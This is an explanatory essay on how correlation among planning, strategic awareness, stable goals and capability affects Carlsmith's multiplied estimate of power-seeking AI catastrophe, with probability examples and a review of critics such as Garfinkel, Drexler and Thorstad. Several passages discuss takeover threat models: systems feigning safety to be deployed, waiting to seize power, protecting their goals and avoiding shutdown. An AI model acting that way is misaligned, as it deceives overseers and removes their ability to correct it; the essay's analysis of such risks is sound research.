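# Correlation among planning, awareness, stable goals and capability in multiplied estimates of AI catastrophe

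## What the estimate multiplies and where the three properties enter

A conjunctive estimate of AI catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of several premises, all of which must be true for the catastrophe to happen. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the worry that people will build AI systems that plan and strategise better than they do, lose control of them, and end up permanently without power. Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

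His argument concerns systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for them. These properties may not arrive together. If each is a separate condition, it seems the estimate should fall, because each additional factor below one makes the product smaller. But if the same training that makes a system capable also makes it plan, understand its situation and keep its goals, there is really only one condition. How much this disagreement changes the estimate depends on where the properties enter the multiplication, which is easy to misread.

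### The six premises

Carlsmith uses "APS system" to mean an AI system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (defined below). He assigns each premise a credence, a degree of belief written as a probability, on the assumption that all the premises before it are true. The last column gives the running product of these credences.

| By 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
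| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
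| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that AI power-seeking causes even though at least one of the six premises is false. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, and his low and high estimates are far apart.

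An author's note of May 2022 raised the estimate to more than 10%. It gave no new credences for the individual premises, so it is unclear which ones he had changed his mind about. Even certainty about premises 1 and 2, with everything else unchanged, would raise the product only to 9.9%, so some of the increase must have come from the later premises or from scenarios the six premises don't cover.

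Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection on the ethics of the long-term future. His notice of that version, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), quotes its conclusion, which again puts the risk at "greater than 10%". The shorter version keeps the same six premises in the same order. Thorstad (2026) lists them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument based on the 2025 text. He adds labels and drops the conditions, but notes that Carlsmith still makes each premise conditional on those before it.

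### Marginal and conditional probability

Those conditions matter a good deal when we multiply probabilities. Suppose two colleagues drive to the same office on 100 winter mornings, and it snows on 20 of them. On a snowy morning each driver has a 50% chance of being late, whether or not the other is late, and on a clear morning neither is ever late. Each is therefore late on about 10 of the 100 mornings. This 10% is the marginal probability, which is the probability of one event considered alone.

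Both drivers are late on about five mornings in 100, not the one in 100 that multiplying 10% by 10% gives. If the first driver is late, it must have snowed, so the chance that the second is late too is 50%. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true, written P(B|A). Multiplying the marginals gives the right answer only when the two events are independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. The drivers' delays are not independent, although neither driver delays the other, because the snow is a common cause, a single factor that makes both delays more likely.

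The rule that works in every case is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A),

which here gives 10% × 50% = 5%. With more events the chain just gets longer: the third factor is the probability of the third event given the first two, and so on. Carlsmith's product has exactly this form. It therefore does not assume that the premises are independent, and a critic who says that it does has misread it. Any correlation is supposed to be inside the credences already. His 40% for premise 5 describes a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power. Before any of that has happened, his probability that events run all the way through premise 5 is 5.4%. Someone who took the premises in Thorstad's unconditional wording, gave each a marginal probability and multiplied would be charging for the same doubts several times over.

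Carlsmith's own figures show the dependence in one place. An appendix to the 2021 report restates the argument in three premises and leaves out the one about incentives. His credence that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones then drops from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying. Given his 80% for strong incentives, the two figures imply a credence of only about 15% if incentives are weak. People may not be able to supply conditional figures like these reliably, and Carlsmith himself warns that they may not adjust far enough for the earlier premises.

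### What makes a system an APS system

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This requires less than superintelligence, since a system can qualify through some of these fields and be mediocre in the rest. He deliberately errs toward including weaker systems, and concedes that some of them would not be much of a threat.

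Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if it works closely enough like one for people to predict its behaviour by treating it as one, whatever algorithm it uses. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, qualifies because it uses a model of the game to pick moves that lead to winning. Various self-driving cars also qualify, as Carlsmith understands them, but thermostats and forest fires do not. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, qualifies, because it carries out long and flexible strategies but may not represent their distant consequences at all.

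A language model counts as a planner only if it chooses its outputs because they promote some objective of its own. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself meet this condition. Carlsmith allows that such a model might be doing something like planning internally while it writes, and that the text alone may not reveal this.

A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, the system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the same models to make its plans. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go. Self-driving cars probably lack it too. A language model might contain a great deal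 of information about power and still lack strategic awareness, if it doesn't use that information to plan.

A group of systems can also have the properties when no member does. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's work with several programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks them into tasks. None of these programs has the goal of running the company, but together they plan with strategic awareness. Finding that each component lacks a property is therefore weak evidence that the whole lacks it.

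### One price for planning and awareness

Carlsmith includes planning and strategic awareness in the definition of an APS system instead of giving either its own premise among the six. The first two premises are that such systems become feasible and that people have strong reasons to build them. Any doubt he has about the combination is included in his credences in those two premises, which multiply to 52%.

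Most of that doubt is about premise 2. Carlsmith bases his 65% for premise 1 on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by work such as Ajeya Cotra's model, which gave more than 65% to "transformative AI" by 2070, and by surveys that asked experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and they give little evidence about whether a system with those abilities will also plan. Carlsmith estimates that separately in premise 2. He gives a 20% chance that the premise is false, mainly because planning and awareness together might not be very useful or necessary, in which case collections of specialised systems, or neural networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, could do the work instead. His reasons for the other 80% start from how useful the two properties seem.

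Anyone who wants to give each property its own probability has to split these two premises rather than add new factors at the end. A sceptic might accept all six credences and then multiply by a further 80% for planning and 70% for awareness. The result, 2.9%, would be wrong even on the sceptic's own assumptions, because the six credences already account for the chance that systems lack those properties.

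Treating those two new factors as independent would also be wrong. On Carlsmith's definition, only a planner can have strategic awareness, so the probability of planning given awareness is 100%. If 80% of highly capable systems plan and 70% have strategic awareness, then 70% have both, not the 56% that multiplying the two figures would give. Separating the factors requires replacing strategic awareness with a looser property, such as knowledge of how power works, which a system can have without planning.

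Changing premise 2 can lower the estimate much more than it can raise it, because Carlsmith already puts the premise at 80%. With the other credences held fixed, the estimate would rise from 5.1% to 6.4% if planning and awareness came with capability so reliably that premise 2 was certain. It would fall to 1.3% if the combination turned out to be rare and useless enough to bring premise 2 down to 20%.

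### Goal stability

The definition of an APS system does not require goal stability, which means keeping the same objectives across time, contexts and tasks. Carlsmith says explicitly that he does not assume a planner's objectives are long-term or constant across circumstances. The system also does not have to plan all the time, and it can still qualify if it has an objective only once somebody gives it a task. Doubts about whether AI systems will have stable goals therefore do not affect premise 1 and have no direct bearing on premise 2. They can lower the estimate only through the later premises.

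In explaining those later credences, Carlsmith discusses time horizon, which is how far into the future an objective reaches. A goal can be stable with a short horizon, as in a system whose goal is always just to finish its current task. It can also have a long horizon without being stable, as when a system adopts a five-year plan and drops it the next day. The two properties overlap in practice, since a scheme that needs months to work will fail if the system keeps the objective for only a week.

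Time horizon first comes up at premise 3. A dangerous system might look attractive because it pretends to be safer than it is, but Carlsmith points out that a system will do this only if it looks far enough ahead to care about being deployed. This is part of why he goes no higher than 40%. At premise 4, he lists short horizons among the reasons why power-seeking might do less than a trillion dollars of damage. He doesn't mention goals when he gives his credence for premise 5, but he does when he discusses how people might correct a failure. Systems with sufficiently long-term objectives, he says, might behave well for a long time after deployment and seize power only when the odds improve. Carlsmith never assigns a probability to stability itself, so anyone who wanted to separate it out would have to work out how much of it he assumed in each of these places. He also doesn't treat it as strictly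 necessary for harm, noting that an extremely capable system can do a lot of damage even in a short time.

Stable goals may also be partly a result of the other properties. Carlsmith lists "goal-content integrity", meaning that a system prevents changes to its objectives, among the aims that would serve almost any objective. His reason is that a system is more likely to achieve an objective if it keeps pursuing it. A planner with strategic awareness can notice this, and if it acts on it, the probability of goal stability given planning and awareness is higher than the marginal probability of goal stability. The effect requires goals that already persist to some degree, because a system whose objectives vanish at the end of each task has little reason to protect them.

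Carlsmith has since separated these properties somewhat further. An automated summary posted with *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) lists agency with strategic planning, motivations that extend over long time horizons, and incentives that make power-seeking the best choice as separate prerequisites for concern. The 2021 report had left long horizons to be covered by the credences for premises 3 and 4.

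## How dependence changes the probability that several things are all true

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% probability to each of three claims about the first AI system to reach advanced capability: that it plans, that it has strategic awareness, and that its goals are stable. The probability that all three claims are true could still be anything from 0% to 50%. It depends on how much the truth of one claim changes the probability of the others, a relationship called event dependence.

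Awareness here means knowing how power works, with or without planning, which is looser than Carlsmith's definition. The example is also only about whether one system has all three properties. That isn't the same as the risk of catastrophe, since some catastrophes may need only one or two of them.

### The chain rule

For three events, the multiplication rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

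Let A be planning, B awareness and C stable goals. The first factor is the probability that a system plans, which is 50% whatever the forecaster believes about dependence. The second is the probability that the system has awareness, given that it plans. The third is the probability that its goals are stable, given that it plans and has awareness.

A forecaster who gives each of three properties a 50% probability can estimate the probability of all three by multiplying the probability of the first, the probability of the second given the first, and the probability of the third given the first two. If she thinks the properties are independent, all three factors are 50% and the product is 12.5%. If she thinks they always occur together, the second and third factors are 100% and the product is 50%, four times as high.

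An estimator can take the properties in any order and get the same result. Suppose 80% of highly capable systems plan, 40% have awareness, and every system with awareness also plans. Starting with awareness gives 40% × 100% = 40%, because all the systems with awareness plan. Starting with planning gives 80% × 50% = 40%, because half the systems that plan have awareness. The conditional probabilities of 100% and 50% describe the same situation here, even though 50% looks like a much bigger doubt.

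### Why splitting a premise does not lower the estimate

Now suppose the forecaster had started with a single estimate, a 25% chance that all three properties hold. A critic tells her that she should give each property its own probability. She agrees, and puts planning at 50%. If she still believes her original 25%, the other two probabilities must multiply to 50%. She might put awareness at 67% given planning, and stable goals at 75% given both, which makes the product of all three 25% again.

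This is true of any set of probabilities that obeys the rules of probability. The package and the list of its parts describe the same event, so they must have the same probability, however many parts she lists.

In practice she may well get a different number, for example by writing down 50% three times and multiplying to get 12.5%. She then has two probabilities for the same event and has to give up at least one of them, but the longer calculation is no reason to prefer the 12.5%. Perhaps the 25% was too high, because she had pictured a scheming agent with all three properties and never asked whether a system could have one without the others. But the mistake could just as easily be in the new figures, if she used the marginal probability of awareness where the formula needed its probability given planning.

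As long as she keeps each property's probability at 50%, splitting the package can change her estimate only by showing her that the old figure assumed too much or too little dependence. The critic therefore has to argue that a system with one of the properties is less likely to have the others than her 25% implied, not just that the properties are distinct. Someone who thinks her figure is too low has to argue that such a system is more likely to have the others than it implied.

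### How far the marginals limit the answer

Even without knowing anything about dependence, the forecaster can work out the lowest and highest possible values. These are called the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in the 1930s from rules already implicit in George Boole's work. For three events they are

max(0, P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − 2) ≤ P(A and B and C) ≤ min(P(A), P(B), P(C)).

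The upper bound is the smallest of the three individual probabilities, because systems with all three properties can't be more common than systems with the rarest one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states more generally that in models where a disaster requires several conditions at once, the disaster can't be more probable than any one of them.

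The lower bound comes from counting the systems that lack at least one property. If each of the three properties is absent from 10 out of 100 systems, at most 30 systems lack one or more, and the total reaches 30 only if no system lacks two. At least 70 systems therefore have all three, which matches the formula, since 90% + 90% + 90% − 200% = 70%.

When each marginal is 50%, the sum of the marginals minus 2 is negative, so the lower bound is 0%. The joint probability can be that low if, for example, half of the systems have exactly one property and the other half have exactly two. The upper bound is 50%. The marginals alone therefore place the joint probability between 0% and 50%, and the forecaster needs some view of how the properties are related to narrow that range.

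### Correlated scores

One simple way to model partial dependence is to give each system a score for each property. The scores follow a normal distribution, and a system has a property if its score for that property is above average, so each property has a marginal probability of 50%. The correlation between any two scores, r, ranges from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match.

The probability that all three scores are above average is then

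1/8 + 3 arcsin(r)/(4π),

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, credit the general version to David. It allows a different correlation for each pair, and adds the three arcsines where the formula above multiplies one by 3.

At r = 0 the formula gives 12.5%, the result for independent properties. At r = 0.5 it gives 25%, the forecaster's original figure. For two properties at r = 0.5, the matching formula, 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), gives 33.3%. A system that plans therefore has a 67% chance of awareness, and one with both properties has a 75% chance of stable goals. At r = 0.8 the joint probability of all three is about 35%.

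The joint probability gets close to its 50% ceiling only when the correlation is very high. Even at r = 0.95, it is about 42%. A forecaster who says that the three properties are "strongly correlated" is therefore not necessarily treating them as one property. She might mean a joint probability of 35%, which is nearly three times the independent figure but still well below 50%.

The correlations need not be equal. Suppose planning and awareness have a correlation of 0.8, while goal stability has a correlation of only 0.2 with each of them. The joint probability is then about 23%, nearly twice what it would be if the three were independent. Most of the increase comes from the correlation between planning and awareness.

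### Scale as a common cause

The scores measure how closely the properties go together, but they don't identify the cause. One possible cause is scale, the amount of computation, data and parameters used in training. Suppose there is a 50% probability that the scale needed for advanced capability is also enough to produce the three properties. Each property has a 90% chance of appearing if it is enough and a 10% chance if it isn't. The marginal probability of each property is still 50%, the average of 90% and 10%.

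The joint probability is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 36.5%.

Almost all of the 36.5% comes from the case in which scale is sufficient. The chain rule gives the same answer and shows how each finding would change the forecaster's estimates. If she finds out that the system plans, her probability that scale is sufficient rises from 50% to 90%, and her probability of awareness rises to 82%. If she also finds out that it has awareness, she becomes almost 99% sure that scale is sufficient and puts stable goals at 89%. Multiplying the initial 50% for planning by 82% and 89% again gives about 36.5%.

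In this model, planning raises the probability of awareness only because it is evidence that scale is sufficient, not because it causes awareness. Once the forecaster knows whether scale is sufficient, the properties are independent. She would put awareness at 90% if scale is sufficient and 10% if it is not, whether or not the system plans.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this relation "screening off". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out the conditions for it. The snow and the two late drivers also meet these conditions, because anyone who already knows that it snowed learns nothing about one driver from the other's delay.

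Because of screening off, the right way to combine the properties' probabilities depends on what the estimate already assumes. Suppose the forecaster decides that no system could reach advanced capability without enough scale to produce the three properties. For a system that is already highly capable, each property then has a 90% chance, and she should multiply the three probabilities as independent, which gives 72.9%. Raising this further because the properties share a cause would count scale twice. If she instead learned that the scale was insufficient, the probability of all three would be 0.1%. The 36.5% is the average of these two cases and applies only while she doesn't know which case holds.

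### When a common cause leaves some dependence behind

This result assumes that scale is the only common cause, which may not be true in real training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two effects of a common cause can remain correlated after we know about that cause, if they also share a second one. The training method could be that second cause. If practice on long tasks encourages both planning and stable goals, the two will still tend to occur together among systems of the same scale.

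Dividing scale into "sufficient" and "insufficient" is also crude. When a common cause has many possible values, sorting them into two groups may not remove all the correlation it produces. Among systems above the threshold, the largest might be the most likely to have each property. A system that plans would then probably be one of the larger ones, and so a little more likely to have awareness.

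There may even be causes that don't screen off their effects from each other. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes a chemical 80% of the time and releases a pollutant whenever it makes the chemical. Once we know the process has started, the two products are still perfectly correlated. Both appear 80% of the time, but multiplying their separate probabilities would give 64%. Clark Glymour disputed the example, objecting that no such factory exists. The encyclopedia's supplement *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that the principle was never meant to cover every shared cause.

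If training worked like Cartwright's factory, it would produce the three properties as a package. Sufficient scale would have a 90% chance of producing all of them and a 10% chance of producing none, and insufficient scale would have the reverse. Each property would still have a marginal probability of 50%, but the joint probability would be 50%, compared with 36.5% if the properties arose independently at each level of scale. So even if scale causes all three properties, they may not amount to one condition, because a system that fails to develop one of them may still be likely to develop the others.

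The correlated scores are also a common-cause model. *Comparison of Bayesian and Frequentist Multiplicity Correction For Testing Mutually Exclusive Hypotheses* (2016) includes a proof that equally correlated normal scores are equivalent to one shared factor plus separate random noise for each score. At r = 0.5, the shared factor and the noise contribute equally to the variation. The main difference is that the shared factor varies by degree, while the scale in the example is either sufficient or not.

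### When each property is likely, or one is rare

These differences shrink when each property is likely. If each has a 90% probability, the probability that all three are true is 72.9% under independence and 90% under perfect correlation. The table compares this case with the original example and with one in which each property is unlikely.

| Probability of each property | Lowest possible | Independent | Correlated scores, r = 0.5 | Highest possible |
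|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 72.9% | 78% | 90% |

If planning, understanding power and keeping its goals each have probability p for a highly capable system, the probability of all three is p under perfect correlation and p³ under independence. The first is 1/p² times the second, which is about 1.2 times when p is 90%, four times at 50% and a hundred times at 10%. People who think each property is almost certain can therefore disagree completely about correlation and still reach similar estimates. Among people who doubt each property, that disagreement can affect the estimates more than anything else in the calculation.

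Correlation also matters less when one property is far less likely than the others. Suppose planning and awareness are each 90% likely, but stable goals only 30%. The probability of having all three is 24.3% if they are independent, and at most 30% however they are correlated. Proving that scale produces all three together would raise the estimate by less than six percentage points. Most of the doubt is about stable goals, so the forecaster would do better to check whether 30% is right.

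### Negative correlation

Dependence can also lower the joint probability if the properties are negatively correlated, meaning that having one makes another less likely. For example, developers might respond to systems that plan well by wiping their memory between tasks, which would leave the best planners with the least stable goals.

In the model with correlated scores, r = −0.2 for every pair gives a joint probability of 7.7%. At r = −0.5 the joint probability is zero, because the three scores always add up to zero and so cannot all be above average. This is also the strongest negative correlation that three equally correlated scores can have, whereas positive correlations can go up to 1.

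The joint probability can also stay above the independent figure when some correlations are negative. If planning and awareness have a correlation of 0.8, and goal stability has a correlation of −0.2 with each of them, the joint probability is still 16.7%, because the strong positive correlation outweighs the two weak negative ones.

Looking only at highly capable systems can create a negative correlation that is absent among AI systems in general. Suppose that planning and awareness are independent, that each is present in half of all systems, and that a system becomes highly capable if it has at least one of them. Three quarters of all systems then qualify. Among these, two thirds plan and two thirds have awareness, but only 33% have both, less than the 44% that multiplying the two shares would give. This is because a capable system that doesn't plan must have awareness. Real capability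 surely doesn't work this simply, but if there are several routes to it, learning that a system became capable by one route is a reason to think it less likely that the system needed another. A correlation measured across all AI systems could therefore mislead a forecaster who cares only about highly capable ones.

Correlations between pairs also may not show how often three properties occur together. Suppose planning and awareness are independent, each occurs in 50% of systems, and goals are stable exactly when a system has both or neither. Every pair of properties is then uncorrelated, yet 25% of systems have all three, because any system with both planning and awareness has stable goals. If goals are instead stable exactly when a system has one but not the other, every pair is again uncorrelated, but no system has all three. Cases this extreme are unlikely in practice, but they show why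 the third factor in the chain rule is the probability of C given both A and B, which studies of one pair at a time may not reveal.

### Adding more conditions

Adding a new requirement, unlike splitting an old one, can lower the joint probability but can't raise it. If the forecaster decides that a dangerous system must also be able to copy itself, the new joint probability is the old one multiplied by the probability that the system has this ability given that it meets all the other requirements. The less certain the new requirement is once the others are met, the more the joint probability falls.

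If the properties are independent and each has a 50% probability, each added property halves the probability that all of them are true. Dependence makes that probability fall much more slowly, as the next table shows for the models used above.

| Number of properties | Independent | Correlated scores, r = 0.5 | Scale as common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.7% | 29.5% |
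| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.4% |

In the figures for r = 0.5, the joint probability of n properties is 1/(n + 1). Each score is then an equal mix of the shared factor and its own noise, so it is above average whenever its noise is greater than the negative of the shared factor. All n scores are above average only if that negative is lower than all n noise terms. The negative and the noise terms are n + 1 independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the lowest.

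For other positive correlations r and large n, Pinasco and colleagues show that the joint probability falls roughly as n^(1 − 1/r), apart from logarithmic factors. At r = 0.8 the exponent is −1/4, so halving the joint probability takes about 16 times as many properties. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026), a mathematical paper on correlated defaults, derives the same leading exponent for individual probabilities other than 50%, although the corrections shrink slowly as n grows.

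In the scale model, the forecaster is almost certain after the first few properties that scale is sufficient, but each further property still has only a 90% chance, so the total keeps falling by about a tenth each time. With correlated scores, each new property lowers the total by a smaller fraction than the one before, because a system that has passed many tests probably has a very high shared factor and will pass the next one too. By 25 properties, the correlated scores give the higher total, 3.8% against 3.6%.

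## The view that the properties come apart and the estimate should fall

The case for a lower estimate is that highly capable AI systems are less likely to plan, understand power or keep their goals than the 5% figure assumes. Much of this case comes from Carlsmith himself, who gives five reasons to doubt his second premise, that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems. He drew heavily on an unpublished list by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who also reviewed his report.

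### Capability without planning or awareness

Many useful tasks seem to need neither planning nor strategic awareness. Carlsmith's examples are translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond to something, and he allows that all the tasks behind advanced capability may be like these. Specialised systems may also have less need of the two properties, and specialisation is an advantage in factories and many other settings. The AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked planning, awareness or both, which may indicate which systems will be in demand later. Developers might also deliberately avoid the two properties because they make a system dangerous or because a system with them might deserve moral concern.

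Carlsmith thinks that inferring how a machine must do a task from how humans do it has a poor record. People who expect planning often argue this way, reasoning that humans plan when they run a company, so a machine that runs one will have to plan too. But when he wrote, nobody could say whether language models like GPT-3 or the StarCraft program AlphaStar planned at all, though one might have expected writing complex code or playing StarCraft to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars also had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it.

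This record is weaker evidence than it looks. The code and StarCraft cases show only that outsiders couldn't tell whether the systems were planning. Driving is the clearest failure of prediction, but it concerns awareness rather than planning, since Carlsmith thinks various self-driving cars do plan. The tasks that matter most for power also differ from translation. Selling a product, running an experiment or winning a war means bringing about a particular result in a complicated world with few chances to practise. Choosing actions by predicting their effects is a very general way to do that. This is the main reason Carlsmith stays at 80% despite his own list.

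Garfinkel questions even this link. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he argues that learning can in principle produce any behaviour that planning can. For example, a version of AlphaGo that couldn't plan could match the real one if it played enough games. Carlsmith replies with tasks that leave no time for practice, such as quickly building a car on a new planet from the strange materials there. Garfinkel does think planning is often far more efficient than collecting enough real experience, so he accepts that people will want planners, but he doesn't think planning is strictly necessary.

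### Services in place of agents

An economy could have enormous AI capability without depending on AI agents. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes one made of "comprehensive AI services". He objects to picturing advanced AI as a mind inside a rational agent, an idealisation that began as a model of human decision makers. He looks instead at how developers produce AI systems and what tasks those systems perform. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A general-purpose agent would pursue open-ended goals for an unlimited period.

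In Drexler's model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, because one of those services develops new ones. AI research is a set of tasks, so automating those tasks speeds up AI progress without any system having to rewrite itself. This process can produce agents, among other things, but progress doesn't depend on them.

Drexler's model separates capability from planning, strategic awareness and stable goals. Drexler argues that high-level design work divides into subtasks that are not agent-like, so capable systems need not be planners. He allows that they may know a great deal about the world, because broad knowledge improves a translation system without widening its task. That knowledge counts as strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense only if the system uses it to plan. Services can work with bounded goals, so no system has to keep an objective from one job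 to the next.

Someone could accept most of this and still give premise 2 a probability of 80%. As Carlsmith points out, many of Drexler's arguments are about whether self-improving or unbounded agents are valuable, and an APS system doesn't have to be either. Drexler also expects self-modifying agents to become easier to build even as they lose their usefulness, and he counts help with building dangerous agents among the risks of a service economy.

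Specialisation also has drawbacks. Carlsmith notes that specialised systems may adapt badly when a task changes, and that several can be harder to coordinate than one general assistant. For tasks with little training data, such as designing a good railway system, developers may have to train a general system first and specialise it afterwards. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, training it to predict text in general before fine-tuning it for jobs such as coding.

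In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more specific proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One component would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty. People could use the system to speed up research and as a guardrail that checks AI agents' planned actions.

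A highly capable Scientist AI would be strong evidence for separability, because scientific research is one of the tasks Carlsmith uses to define advanced capability. But restricting a system to answering questions would not be enough to stop it planning. Carlsmith says that such a system may still be an agent, and that good prediction may benefit from planning what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. The developers would have to keep objectives of that kind out of the system, as well as denying it the means to act. Even if they succeeded, premise 2 would become less likely only if customers who could have a Scientist AI no longer had strong reasons to want agents. The proposal to use Scientist AI as a guardrail assumes that some people will build agents anyway.

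### What difference modularity makes

Advanced capability might also come from many systems working together. Garfinkel notes that most of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, such as engineering, take more than one person. Thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station, using many pieces of software. A single neural network might one day do all of that work, but Garfinkel would bet on a significant degree of modularity.

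Carlsmith answers with his example of the automated chief executive, arguing that an economy full of modules could still contain APS systems because modules can plan together. Garfinkel accepts this and agrees that a fully automated corporation might count as a planner even if none of its parts did. But he questions whether such a planner would be dangerous in the same way as a single system.

Garfinkel suggests that power-seeking would differ in several ways if it arose only from the interaction of many systems. The problem might come from how people connected the models, and have little to do with how they trained each one. Understanding the whole might be more like understanding a large institution than interpreting a neural network. Keeping humans involved in certain steps would also be a more promising safeguard than it would be against an individual system that seeks power. Garfinkel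 is more optimistic about this scenario, and Carlsmith agrees with him.

Carlsmith, however, doubts that modularity helps in itself. A trained network might have specialised parts, but this matters only if it makes the network easier to understand or control. If people need machine learning because they can't program basic cognitive tasks by hand, much of the useful thinking may happen inside the modules. An automated corporation could then be as hard to understand as an institution and as opaque as a neural network. Human involvement may not last either. As the systems get faster, people who perform or approve individual steps slow them down more, which creates pressure to automate those steps.

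Modularity therefore mainly affects how hard APS systems are to control, which the later premises cover. Garfinkel's answers fit this reading. He gives premise 2 the same 80% as Carlsmith, and names premise 3 as their most important disagreement. He also suggests that Carlsmith might define APS systems more narrowly, to exclude a loose network of thousands of models. That would make premise 2 less likely without making such networks safer, so anyone who adopted the narrower definition would have to estimate the risk from these networks separately and add it back.

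### Useful power and catastrophic power-seeking

Even a system that plans, understands power and keeps its goals might not seek much power. The usual reason for expecting it to do so is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad argues that this idea runs together three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
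- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad admits that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization can therefore be true while Goal Pursuit is false, if agents have several goals and won't sacrifice the rest for one. Goal Pursuit can also be true without Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

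The talk of goals hides a condition about how much weight a system gives to everything its pursuit of power would damage. A system can be misaligned without meeting this condition. In Thorstad's example, a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh that concern. Stable goals don't ensure that a system meets this condition, and may even make it less likely, since a system that reliably cares about people is safer if its goals never change.

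Garfinkel gives a similar case in his answers to Open Philanthropy. Developers train a system to avoid violence and to stay away from doors marked "fire exit", but the training environment contains only one such door. In a new building the system still avoids violence, but it walks through other fire exits. Its objectives are wrong, but not in a way that obviously gives it a reason to seek power. Carlsmith calls the example useful and suggests that goals about outcomes may lead to power-seeking more readily than goals that work like rules of conduct.

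Thorstad doubts that training will produce the extreme misalignment that catastrophe requires. Known failures include an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, but he points out that many such examples involve very simple systems. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence against the idea that an AI would follow instructions without understanding what people mean by them. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, because a model can describe the right action without being disposed to take it. Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them.

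Some researchers have tried to establish the link between goals and power mathematically. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that can move to states with more or fewer options. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three states and settle in whichever it likes best. If we randomly assign a different reward to each of the four states, shutdown gets the highest reward a quarter of the time. In the other 75% of assignments, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, provided it cares enough about the future to disregard what it loses on the way to its preferred state.

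Thorstad replies that we can't learn which assignments training is likely to produce by counting the possible ones. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could have the opposite values, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have had them, and listing more crimes he might commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

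He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland 75% of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents should choose to go there and stay. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless. But a sensible agent might see little difference between one harmless state and nine, in which case the number of options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

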